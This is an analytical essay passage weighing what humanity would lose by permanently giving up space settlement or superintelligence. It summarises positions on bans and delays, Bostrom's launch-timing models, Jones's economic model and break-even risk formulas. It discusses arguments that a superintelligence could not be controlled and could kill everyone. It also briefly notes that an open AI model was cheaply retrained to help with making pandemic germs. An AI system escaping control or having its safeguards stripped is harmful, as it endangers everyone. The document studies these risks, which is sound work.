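Most of these writers don't want to give up settlement forever. Deudney uses the word "relinquish", but he means for at least the next several centuries, and he accepts that humanity must eventually leave the Earth to survive. Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people have solved the problem of governing a galaxy. Peppiatt would wait "unless and until" people can reliably prevent the suffering, and thinks that settlement inside the Solar System may be easier to govern. Torres comes closest to giving it up forever by recommending a delay with no limit.

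Peppiatt argues that people should not take a step now if it is irreversible, carries a real risk of catastrophe that nobody can yet prevent, and can be postponed without losing comparable benefits. Space settlement easily meets the last condition, since waiting even a million years would put very few galaxies out of reach. But the argument supports only a delay, not a permanent ban.

People may be able to stay on Earth even after the brightening Sun would otherwise have made it uninhabitable. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) considers keeping the planet alive with an artificial sun. It argues that spreading out among the stars would be more dangerous than staying together, because people can predict astronomical events but not how separate civilizations will develop. But everyone would then depend on one artificial sun, and a single failure or act of sabotage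 could be fatal.

People could use the delay to agree on rules. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026) describes proposals to write founding charters before settlers leave, but points out that rules for life inside a settlement don't cover its relations with other settlements. Ord would bind all settlements to a common constitution that forbids attacks and the weapons to carry them out. Such an agreement has to come before the first fast launch because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes, nobody may be able to catch whoever leaves first, although later ships could overtake early ones that were slow.

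Waiting could turn into giving up if the conditions are too strict. Stone's government would have to be impossible to overthrow, know every route to disaster, detect anyone who took one and be able to stop them. Stone admits that some of these requirements "basically describe God". If they are all necessary and nobody can meet them, a permanent ban loses little, because a settled galaxy would have destroyed itself, but if looser conditions would have been enough, the ban gives up almost everything settlement could have achieved.

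People could reduce that loss by allowing some settlement while they wait. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the danger of uncontrolled replication is a reason to limit expansion, for example to probes that copy themselves only a fixed number of times, rather than proof that all expansion is irrational. In Ord's model, adding even a second planet cuts the risk of losing everything from 10 percent to 1 percent per century.

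## Superintelligence: what never building it would cost

Most critics of space settlement want people to wait, not to stay on Earth forever, and most people who want to ban superintelligence also want a delay rather than a permanent ban. The difference is especially important for superintelligence because it might invent many of the other technologies that people argue about.

### Who says never?

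Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a worldwide treaty with no end date, and the draft treaty on the book's website aims to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions". But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

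Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more explicit. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes a 2024 MIRI report's statement that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Malo Bourgon of MIRI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building a superintelligence at some point would be great. MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone the technology until people can develop it safely, which might take decades.

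The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* also calls for a conditional ban. Governments would not lift it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably". If scientists never agreed, the ban would last forever.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the AI company OpenAI, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They were stating a preference between two bad outcomes, not planning to give anything up, and in the same post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They want AI companies to agree on how far their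 systems may exceed human abilities, and they would loosen the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Faisal (2026) quotes their reason in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*: even if an AI had exactly the goals its makers intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Humanity would lose as much from such limits as from a permanent ban only if people stopped loosening them.

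The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes much closer to "never". "A pause is not enough," he said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). "It has to be a permanent ban." His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A safe superintelligence would have to avoid making even one serious mistake, forever, while it improved itself and while criminals tried to hack it.
2. Complex software is never that reliable.
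3. Testing can't solve the problem, because people can't predict what a much smarter system will do. They can list the ways a flight-booking program might go wrong, but not the ways a new kind of physics might be dangerous.
4. People can control one another because they are all about equally intelligent. They would have no such advantage over something far smarter.
5. People could therefore never control a superintelligence, and it would sooner or later do something terrible to them.

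Yampolskiy compares a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. When he puts the risk of extinction at 99 percent, he means that control is impossible, and the exact number doesn't matter beyond that.

If Yampolskiy is right, a permanent ban has no opportunity cost, because no future with superintelligence would be good. But the first and last steps of his argument are doubtful, since people might survive many of a superintelligence's mistakes, and a mind they couldn't control might still treat them well. Yampolskiy allows that he could be wrong in *Roman Yampolskiy*, an episode of the podcast Into the Impossible, where he asks for a moratorium until somebody solves the problem of control. He says the moratorium "becomes a permanent ban" if nobody can solve it, but that he will be happy to enjoy utopia if somebody does.

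He also thinks people would lose very little, because they could get "all the economic and knowledge benefits" from AI systems that are each superhuman at one job, such as curing a particular disease.

### The cost of being slow

People who never built superintelligence might develop other technologies later, or never develop some of them. They might also die in a disaster that a superintelligence would have prevented.

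Suppose a superintelligence could develop every useful technology within a few decades, and people would need 100,000 years without it. That is about twenty times as long as writing has existed, but only 0.01 percent of a billion-year future. By Ord's figures, about 300,000 galaxies would move out of reach in that time, or 0.0015 percent of those reachable now.

The result depends on how much slower people are:

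share of the future lost = (years the superintelligence needs × how many times slower people are) ÷ length of the future

If a superintelligence needed ten years to make a set of discoveries, people working 10,000 times slower would need 100,000 years. People a million times slower would need 10 million years, or 1 percent of a billion-year future, and people 100 million times slower would need all of it. Yampolskiy imagines machines that think a billion times faster than we do. If people were that much slower at making the discoveries, they would run out of time, which would be as bad as being unable to make them.

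That comparison exaggerates the difference, because millions of people can work on a problem at once. Experiments also take time. A superintelligence studying how a drug affects people over twenty years might have to wait twenty years, unless it could simulate the human body very accurately.

### Discoveries that no lesser mind could make

A permanent limit on what people could discover would be much worse than a delay. If people needed a superintelligence to find a way to make computers 1 percent more efficient, they would lose a hundred times as much by never finding it as through the 100,000-year delay.

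Bourgon compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse or an ant. Mice would never invent computers, however long they had. Unlike mice, though, people can write things down and build on the work of everyone who came before them.

Brian Keating, the host of Into the Impossible, attributed to the physicist David Deutsch the view that humans are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that has an explanation. Yampolskiy agreed that an average person with a pencil, paper and infinite time could probably figure out everything. But he said that in practice our lives and memories are too short, and nobody could check a proof a billion pages long.

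A recent proof is a good test of this point. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*) and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

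But other mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day by running several checking programs. People now know that the hypothesis is true and can rely on it, although nobody fully understands why it is true. A billion-page proof might not be a great obstacle either, since a checking program doesn't have to be intelligent.

People may not have needed AI to find a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft of a different proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, one person solved the most famous problem in mathematics at about the same time as Claude, so AI did not overcome any limit on human ability in this case.

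However, one theorem can't show that people would eventually discover everything. People had been asking about the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and a superintelligence might think of questions that would never occur to us. Checking programs also work only for claims that somebody can state precisely. No program can check a theory about which futures are worth wanting, and a civilization that got this wrong could waste everything it reached. Yampolskiy thinks AI could also surpass people in wisdom if somebody could define wisdom and propose how to measure it, but defining and measuring it may be the hardest part.

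The case for a limit is weaker in engineering, where the laws of physics restrict what any mind can build. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding considers whether physics allows far more than we now realize. He thinks people would "presumably" discover this potential eventually and then use it up, even if it took them longer. Bostrom's largest total, 10⁵² lives, requires starships, efficient computers and emulated minds, but no superintelligence. If slower minds could develop these, a civilization that gave up superintelligence could support just as many lives.

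### The lives of superintelligent minds

Counting lives equally leaves out the possibility that a superintelligent mind's life would be worth more than a human's. Such a mind might feel or understand things that we can't. Bostrom sets aside the moral status of digital minds in his paper on timing because he considers the subject important but hard to handle.

The energy within reach is limited, so kinds of minds should be compared by how much value they get from each unit of it. Suppose a superintelligent mind used a thousand times as much energy as an emulated human. It would be the better use of that energy only if its life were worth more than a thousand human lives. If its life were worth a million human lives, a civilization of emulated humans would miss 99.9 percent of the possible value. If its life were worth only one human life, or if it had no experiences, people would lose nothing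 by leaving such minds out of the future.

Nobody knows how to choose between these numbers, so this may be the largest loss of all or no loss. A civilization could also reduce the loss by slowly enhancing its members until they had the same experiences a superintelligence would have.

### AI that stops short of superintelligence

Yampolskiy proposes replacing superintelligence with a separate AI system for each problem. His example is a model that predicts how proteins fold but can't drive a car or play chess. Nielsen (2025) mentions another in *ASI existential risk*: Google's AlphaChip, which lays out computer chips in hours, while human engineers need weeks or months. The Future of Life Institute also presents AI tools as the alternative to superintelligence in its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

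Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers everyday questions, not a narrow system of this kind. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude supplied a key step near the end. The proof is therefore good evidence for what experts can do with general AI that falls short of superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that people could manage with narrow tools alone.

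With this kind of AI, people may be far faster than the 100,000-year estimate assumes. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems, along with the Riemann hypothesis. A month later it released 706 significant results at once. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

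However, Williams warns that the skills needed for the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematicians also don't have to wait for cells to grow or for test engines to wear out. The proof is therefore weak evidence of how soon the same kind of AI could help people reverse aging or build a starship.

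People can use this substitute only if the ban allows it. The treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would have governments monitor any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations and forbid any above 10²⁴. The best models of 2026 almost certainly took far more than the higher limit. If people kept such a limit forever, they would give up new models like the one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, as well as superintelligence. MIRI wants a wide margin of safety for the same reason some biologists want one around mirror bacteria, but MIRI's margin would also rule out the best substitute.

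The margin would be hard to narrow much further, because the best substitutes are also the closest to superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Such uranium is not ready for a bomb, but most of the enrichment work is done.

### Smarter people and copied brains

People could also try to become more intelligent themselves. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to guide the world safely to superintelligence. If people gave up superintelligence for good, the same geniuses could work on medicine and starships instead. Enhancement would be slow, because each generation takes about 25 years to grow up, but 100,000 years would be enough time for 4,000 generations.

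Truthdig's article condemns this idea as eugenics. Nielsen objects for a different reason: enhancement would not remove the danger. Nielsen thinks the main threat from superintelligence is that a deeper understanding of nature makes terrible weapons easier to build, and an enhanced human could discover such a weapon just as a machine could. If people gave up superintelligence for this reason, they would have to give up enhancement too.

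Emulated minds would be much faster than generations of enhanced children. An emulation that ran at a thousand times human speed could do 100,000 years of thinking in a century, and people could make as many copies of the best scientists as their computers could run. But an emulated scientist is still a human mind, so emulation would help more with speed than with any limit on what humans can understand. A large team of fast emulations might also count as a superintelligence, and a page on the forum site GreaterWrong lists emulation as a possible route to one, along with genetic engineering and brain-computer links.

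The wording of a ban therefore matters a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban both research into better algorithms and the computing infrastructure for advanced AI. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second, a single emulated mind would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four months. The limit applies only to training, but a brain learns whenever it is awake, so a permanent treaty would need an exception for emulated people. Without one, a civilization would lose nearly all the possible lives, even if it had no need for superintelligence.

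If people rejected all these substitutes, they would have to rely on ordinary human effort over a very long time. Each generation would have to learn what earlier ones had discovered, and eventually a lifetime might be too short to learn enough to add anything new. People could put this off by specializing more narrowly, living longer and using better tools. They would also have to survive long enough to finish the work.

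### Protection from other dangers

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with the right goals could make civilization much safer. It could predict the consequences of major decisions, help governments avoid wars, and develop defenses against engineered diseases. This protection could be worth far more than the extra speed, because people who take longer to develop their own defenses are in danger for longer:

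chance of surviving = (1 − risk per century)^(number of centuries)

The table applies this to a period of 100,000 years.

| Risk of extinction per century | Chance of surviving 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million (asteroids alone) | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% |

With an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, people would have a 63 percent chance of dying out before they finished. The loss from that risk is more than 6,000 times as large as the loss from the delay itself.

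The figures assume that the risk never changes and that a superintelligence would remove it immediately. A slower civilization could also make itself safer over time, and a small risk that keeps halving adds up to very little. The table is therefore a strong reason to reduce other risks quickly, but a reason to build superintelligence only if nothing else can reduce them enough.

Nielsen doubts that superintelligence would make people safer. He worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap weapon that is easy to make and use and could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one so far, but Nielsen thinks superintelligent systems might quickly find recipes that people would have needed centuries to discover, or would never have discovered.

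Nielsen thinks that giving a system good goals would not solve this problem, because other people could build a system without those goals or remove its safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available AI model to give much more help with making pandemic germs. Researchers also can't easily avoid the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to nuclear weapons, computer chips and much of modern medicine.

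This argument works better for a delay than for a permanent ban. A civilization that plans to reach technological maturity slowly will probably make many of the same discoveries, but with more time to prepare for each one. A permanent ban would prevent only those disasters that depend on discoveries no slower mind could ever make. If there are many such discoveries, we should expect the ban to prevent many beneficial ones too.

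The danger also depends on who has the superintelligence. A single system under trustworthy control might be able to stop anyone from using a recipe for ruin, while a world where everyone had a superintelligence could be more dangerous than a world with none. Bostrom has the first situation in mind and Nielsen the second, so both could be right.

### Does a future without advanced AI mean stagnation?

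Some people who give great weight to the long-term future think that never developing advanced AI would be almost as bad as extinction. They argue as follows:

1. An existential catastrophe can be a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction.
2. Nearly all of humanity's potential depends on technological maturity, including settling the stars, mastering biology and preventing every kind of natural disaster.
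3. These tasks are too complex for people to manage without advanced AI.
4. A future without advanced AI would therefore be one of permanent stagnation, in which people realized only a tiny fraction of their potential.
5. A tiny fraction is hardly better than nothing, so the loss would be comparable to extinction.

The first two steps follow Bostrom, and the fifth is reasonable for anyone who values the future in proportion to its size. By the earlier estimates, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives if people stayed on Earth as biological beings, out of a possible 10⁵².

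The third step is the weak one. The argument counts as "advanced AI" any system that can make plans and understand how gaining power would affect them, and such a system could fall far short of superintelligence. So even if the argument is correct, it shows only that people shouldn't give up all capable AI. They could give up superintelligence, keep the rest and avoid stagnation.

The argument may also rest on too low an estimate of what people can do without advanced AI. Asteroids are a very small danger, and NASA changed the orbit of one in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. The world economy is too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole, but it still works because millions of people each manage a small part of it. Settlers with ordinary automation might run an industry near another star in the same way. Unsupervised probes seem to need capable AI, as Ellery acknowledges, but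 nobody has shown that they need a superintelligence.

Some people defend the third step by arguing that some scientific projects might take thousands of years without AI. But a 10,000-year project would take up only 0.001 percent of a billion-year future. To show that people would stagnate, one would have to find something essential that they could never do, however long they tried.

It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that people would merely be less likely to reach maturity without superintelligence. If there is a 10 percent chance that they could never reach it without superintelligence, a permanent ban loses about 10 percent of the expected value of the future, or a thousand times as much as the 100,000-year delay. The Riemann proof is a modest reason to lower this probability. AI short of superintelligence can evidently do some very difficult intellectual work, but the doubt is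 mostly about engineering and government, which the proof did not involve.

People would learn more by working on the problem. If they were still stuck after 10,000 years, a conditional ban would let them reconsider and build a superintelligence, perhaps with much better knowledge of how to control it. If they had promised never to build one, they would have to stay stuck or break the promise.

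## How much risk people alive today should accept

Later generations might lose very little by giving up superintelligence if they could make the same discoveries more slowly. But people alive today can't wait that long. If a superintelligence could cure aging and nothing else could do so in time, a ban would deprive each of them of centuries of life.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so the enormous number of possible future lives adds nothing. Bostrom based earlier arguments on those lives, but in his 2026 paper on timing he counts only people alive now. He argues that for them, building superintelligence is like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

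### Now or never

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended would cure aging, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch might instead kill everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 years > 40 years

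This is true for any risk below 97 percent.

The general rule follows from the fact that someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying lives another 1/m years on average. Let m₀ be the death rate and q₀ the quality of life without superintelligence, and m₁ and q₁ the same things after a successful launch. Launching is the better gamble when (1 − risk) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, or:

risk < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

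The table shows the highest acceptable risk.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

If all that matters is the remaining life expectancy of people alive today, even 20 extra years would justify a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

The 97 percent figure holds only if nobody would cure aging in time without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine had a 10 percent chance of giving people alive today the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 87 percent. With a 50 percent chance, it would fall to 49 percent.

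The figure also assumes that everyone gets the cure. One reader of the paper considered a case in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, which would justify a risk of only about 1 in 80,000.

### Waiting for a safer launch

People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and a year of research would cut that risk by a tenth, to 45 percent, a gain of 5 percentage points. But in Bostrom's model one person in 40 dies each year, and each of them would have had a 50 percent chance of a very long life if the launch had happened today. Their deaths lower the average person's chance of a very long life by about 1.25 points, which is less than the gain, so it is better to wait. If a year of research cut the risk by only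 a hundredth, waiting would gain half a point and lose the same 1.25, so it would be better to launch now.

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table gives this level and Bostrom's best waiting times for several starting risks.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
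|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

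(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

An early launch is best when safety research progresses either very quickly or very slowly. If research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, a short wait removes nearly all of it. If research cuts the risk by only 0.1 percent a year, far more people die during the wait than the added safety would save. The longest waits are justified between these extremes, when research is slow but still reduces the risk enough to make up for the delay.

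The model's constant death rate of one in 40 a year is too high for a short wait. At that rate, about 200 million people would die each year. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than 1 percent of the population, because most people's risk of dying is low now and rises as they age. With realistic death rates, if researchers could cut the technology's risk by 10 percent a year, people should wait until it was below 10 percent rather than launch at 19 percent.

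### How much a very long life is worth

Many people care less about their distant future than their near future. If each year counts for 3 percent less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, while 40 expected years are worth 18. The gain is much smaller, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. To allow for this, the paper uses a curve from studies of how people value their health. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. But hardly anyone in such studies can have thought seriously about living for a thousand years. If people valued 1,400 years only twice as much as 40, they should accept a risk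 of at most 50 percent, even without discounting.

The next table shows how these adjustments change the choice between now and never, using the paper's formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, and extra years are worth less to people who have many | 61% |

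Bostrom also recalculates the waiting times with all three adjustments.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Wait if it starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | Never launch | Never launch |
| 0.1% | None | 3 days | 1.9 years | 123 years | 294 years |
| 1% | None | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 46.3 years |
| 10% | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |
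| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |

On these assumptions, people alive today should favor giving up superintelligence forever if the risk is above 61 percent and research can't reduce it. For them, a wait of 123 or 294 years would be much the same as giving it up, since almost none would live to see the launch. But most of the waits are short, and the risk at launch can still be very high. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year from a starting level of 50 percent or more, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21 percent.

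A better life after launch makes people keener to launch, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people should wait if the risk were above 34 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, because waiting would improve their chance of getting it.

### A pause just before launch

Researchers will probably learn most about a system's safety once they can test it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after the system exists, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. The best pause lasts about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. The longer pauses end just as the risk begins to fall more slowly.

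People alive today may also gain from building the system sooner if safety research goes faster once it exists. Suppose the system is ten years away, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until then. If developers could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to build it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

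If a cure for aging developed without superintelligence cut death rates to the post-launch level before anyone launched one, the best pause for an 80 percent risk would rise from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 if people discounted later years by 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent. Several readers suggested preserving the bodies or brains of people who die so that doctors might one day revive them. If that worked half the time, about half as many lives would be lost by waiting. Bostrom agrees that progress in preservation or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but notes that very few people have signed up to be preserved.

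### The old, the sick and the poor

The best time to launch differs from person to person. By the simplest formula, someone with 10 years left to live should accept a risk of up to 99.3 percent, and someone with 70 years left up to 95 percent. How long each person can wait matters more than this difference, because a healthy young person can wait decades for a safer launch and a dying person can't. People whose lives are poor or miserable also have less to lose.

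Many philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from it.

On one view of fairness, though, the young have the stronger claim. If about 70 years make a full life, old people have already had theirs, while a failed launch would take most of a child's. That would justify a much longer wait. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age is unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people value their time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

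### Jones counts income as well as years

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) starts from economic growth and gets much lower figures for many people. He asks when people should continue the rapid progress of AI and when they should stop it. In one example, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. After 40 years, there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone had died, but if people survived, they would consume about 50 times as much. According to *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, an account of the work by the Stanford institute SIEPR, people would accept that gamble if every doubling of consumption improved their lives by the same amount.

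Most of the disagreement is about that condition. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value, with an extra dollar worth 1/income^γ. Every doubling of income is worth the same if γ is 1, but if γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, so all the later doublings together are worth only as much as the first. Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at the start or raises growth to 10 percent a year. People should accept a 33 percent risk if γ is 1, but 2 percent or less if γ is 2 or 3.

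An example with an invented number shows why the acceptable risk falls so far. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income. If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year only from six to seven times today's income, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for that wealth. If γ is 3, the value rises to 6.5 times today's income and the limit is about 8 percent. The limits are lower still because growth takes decades to make people rich.

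Houlden (2024), a summary for non-economists also called *The AI Dilemma*, lists three main factors in the model: the growth AI brings, the danger it poses, and how quickly extra consumption loses value. According to Bostrom, people in the model should accept far more risk if AI also reduces death rates. An extra year lets a person enjoy everything they have, whereas a fourth television adds little to a life that already has three. If superintelligence halved the death rate without making anyone richer, it would double people's remaining years, which would justify a risk of up to 50 percent by Bostrom's simplest formula.

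The risk that someone alive today should accept could therefore be 2 percent or 97 percent, depending mainly on whether superintelligence would cure aging and how much they would value the extra centuries. Cheap goods alone justify very little risk for people who already live comfortably.

### Killing most people so that a few live longer

Bostrom adds in a note that the "risk" in the formula could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader objected that the formula would then permit killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. The reader argued that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse, because killing 97 percent of people would at least leave survivors who could have descendants.

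Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out fairness. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. These replies are reasonable, but the paper's more elaborate models also treat the two cases as equal, since they average over each person's prospects as the formula does. They differ only in allowing a smaller share of people to die.

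In the models, a failed launch also means immediate death, but another reader pointed out that it could be worse than death. A superintelligence might obey a few powerful people who kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

### What people want besides a long life

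The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper replaces people's actual preferences with their expected well-being. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Many people also want their grandchildren to have good lives and humanity to continue.

Bostrom thinks the effects of love for other people roughly cancel out. Old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This argument covers only people who are already alive. A wish for humanity to survive is not offset in this way, and Bostrom accepts that it belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

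People disagree about how strong that wish is. One critic argued that practically any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all the people now alive lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the current population than on future generations, and may even leave future generations worse off by running up debts. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. This evidence shows that people care more about the present than the future, but not that they care so little about the future that they would take a 20 percent risk of ending it.

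Häggström also accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while keeping an excuse ready, since Bostrom can always disown the paper's conclusions as the result of one moral view. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before one that considers future generations. Bostrom told other critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it deserves some weight.

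Häggström's strongest objection is that a launch would risk everyone's life without their consent, including people who had said no, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that the paper never mentions it. Bostrom, answering a similar complaint, said that a cost-benefit analysis can inform a choice no matter who ought to make it. That is true, but it means that the acceptable risk in the tables is what people might reasonably choose for themselves, not what a company or government may impose on them.

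Even a modest concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. The reader who found the error in the waiting times calculated what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for their descendants. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008. The risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

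## The break-even risk when the whole future counts

If every future life counts as much as a present one, how long people alive today have left to live hardly matters. The choice then depends on how good the whole future could be with the technology, how good it could be without it, and how bad a catastrophe would be. These three quantities determine the break-even risk for any dangerous technology.

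### The formula

Let V be the value of the future if people develop the technology and it works, v the value of the best future without it, and D the badness of a catastrophe. Extinction counts as zero, so D is zero if the catastrophe kills everyone and positive if it leads to something worse. If the probability of catastrophe is p, then:

value of developing = (1 − p) × V − p × D

value of relinquishing = v

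The two choices are equally good when p equals:

break-even risk = (V − v) ÷ (V + D)

The numerator is the opportunity cost, and the denominator is the difference in value between success and catastrophe. When catastrophe means extinction, the formula simplifies to 1 − v/V, the share of the best future's value that people lose by giving up the technology. Bostrom's rule for people alive today has the same form, but uses years of life instead of the value of the whole future.

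Suppose people could never leave the Earth without some technology. A billion people living here for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life between them, compared with 10³⁴ if they could settle every habitable planet within reach. The break-even risk is then 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, or 99.99999999999999 percent, because a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of 10³⁴ years is worth as much, on average, as 10¹⁸ years for certain.

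Substitutes for the technology lower the break-even risk. If people could reach 90 percent of the best future by other means, it would be 10 percent.

A catastrophe worse than extinction also lowers the limit. Bostrom mentions in a note that some states may be much worse than death, though he leaves them out of his analysis. If the catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good, D equals V and every limit falls by half. The highest acceptable risk is then about one half, even for a technology that nothing can replace. If the catastrophe would be ten times that bad, the highest acceptable risk is 9 percent.

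| What people could reach without the technology | Break-even risk if catastrophe means extinction | If catastrophe is as bad as success is good |
|---|---|---|
| The whole of the best future | 0% | 0% |
| 99.99% (a delay of 100,000 years in a billion) | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% (computers half as efficient forever) | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1% (computers a thousand times less efficient) | 99.9% | About 50% |
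| One part in 10¹⁶ (life on Earth only) | 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | About 50% |

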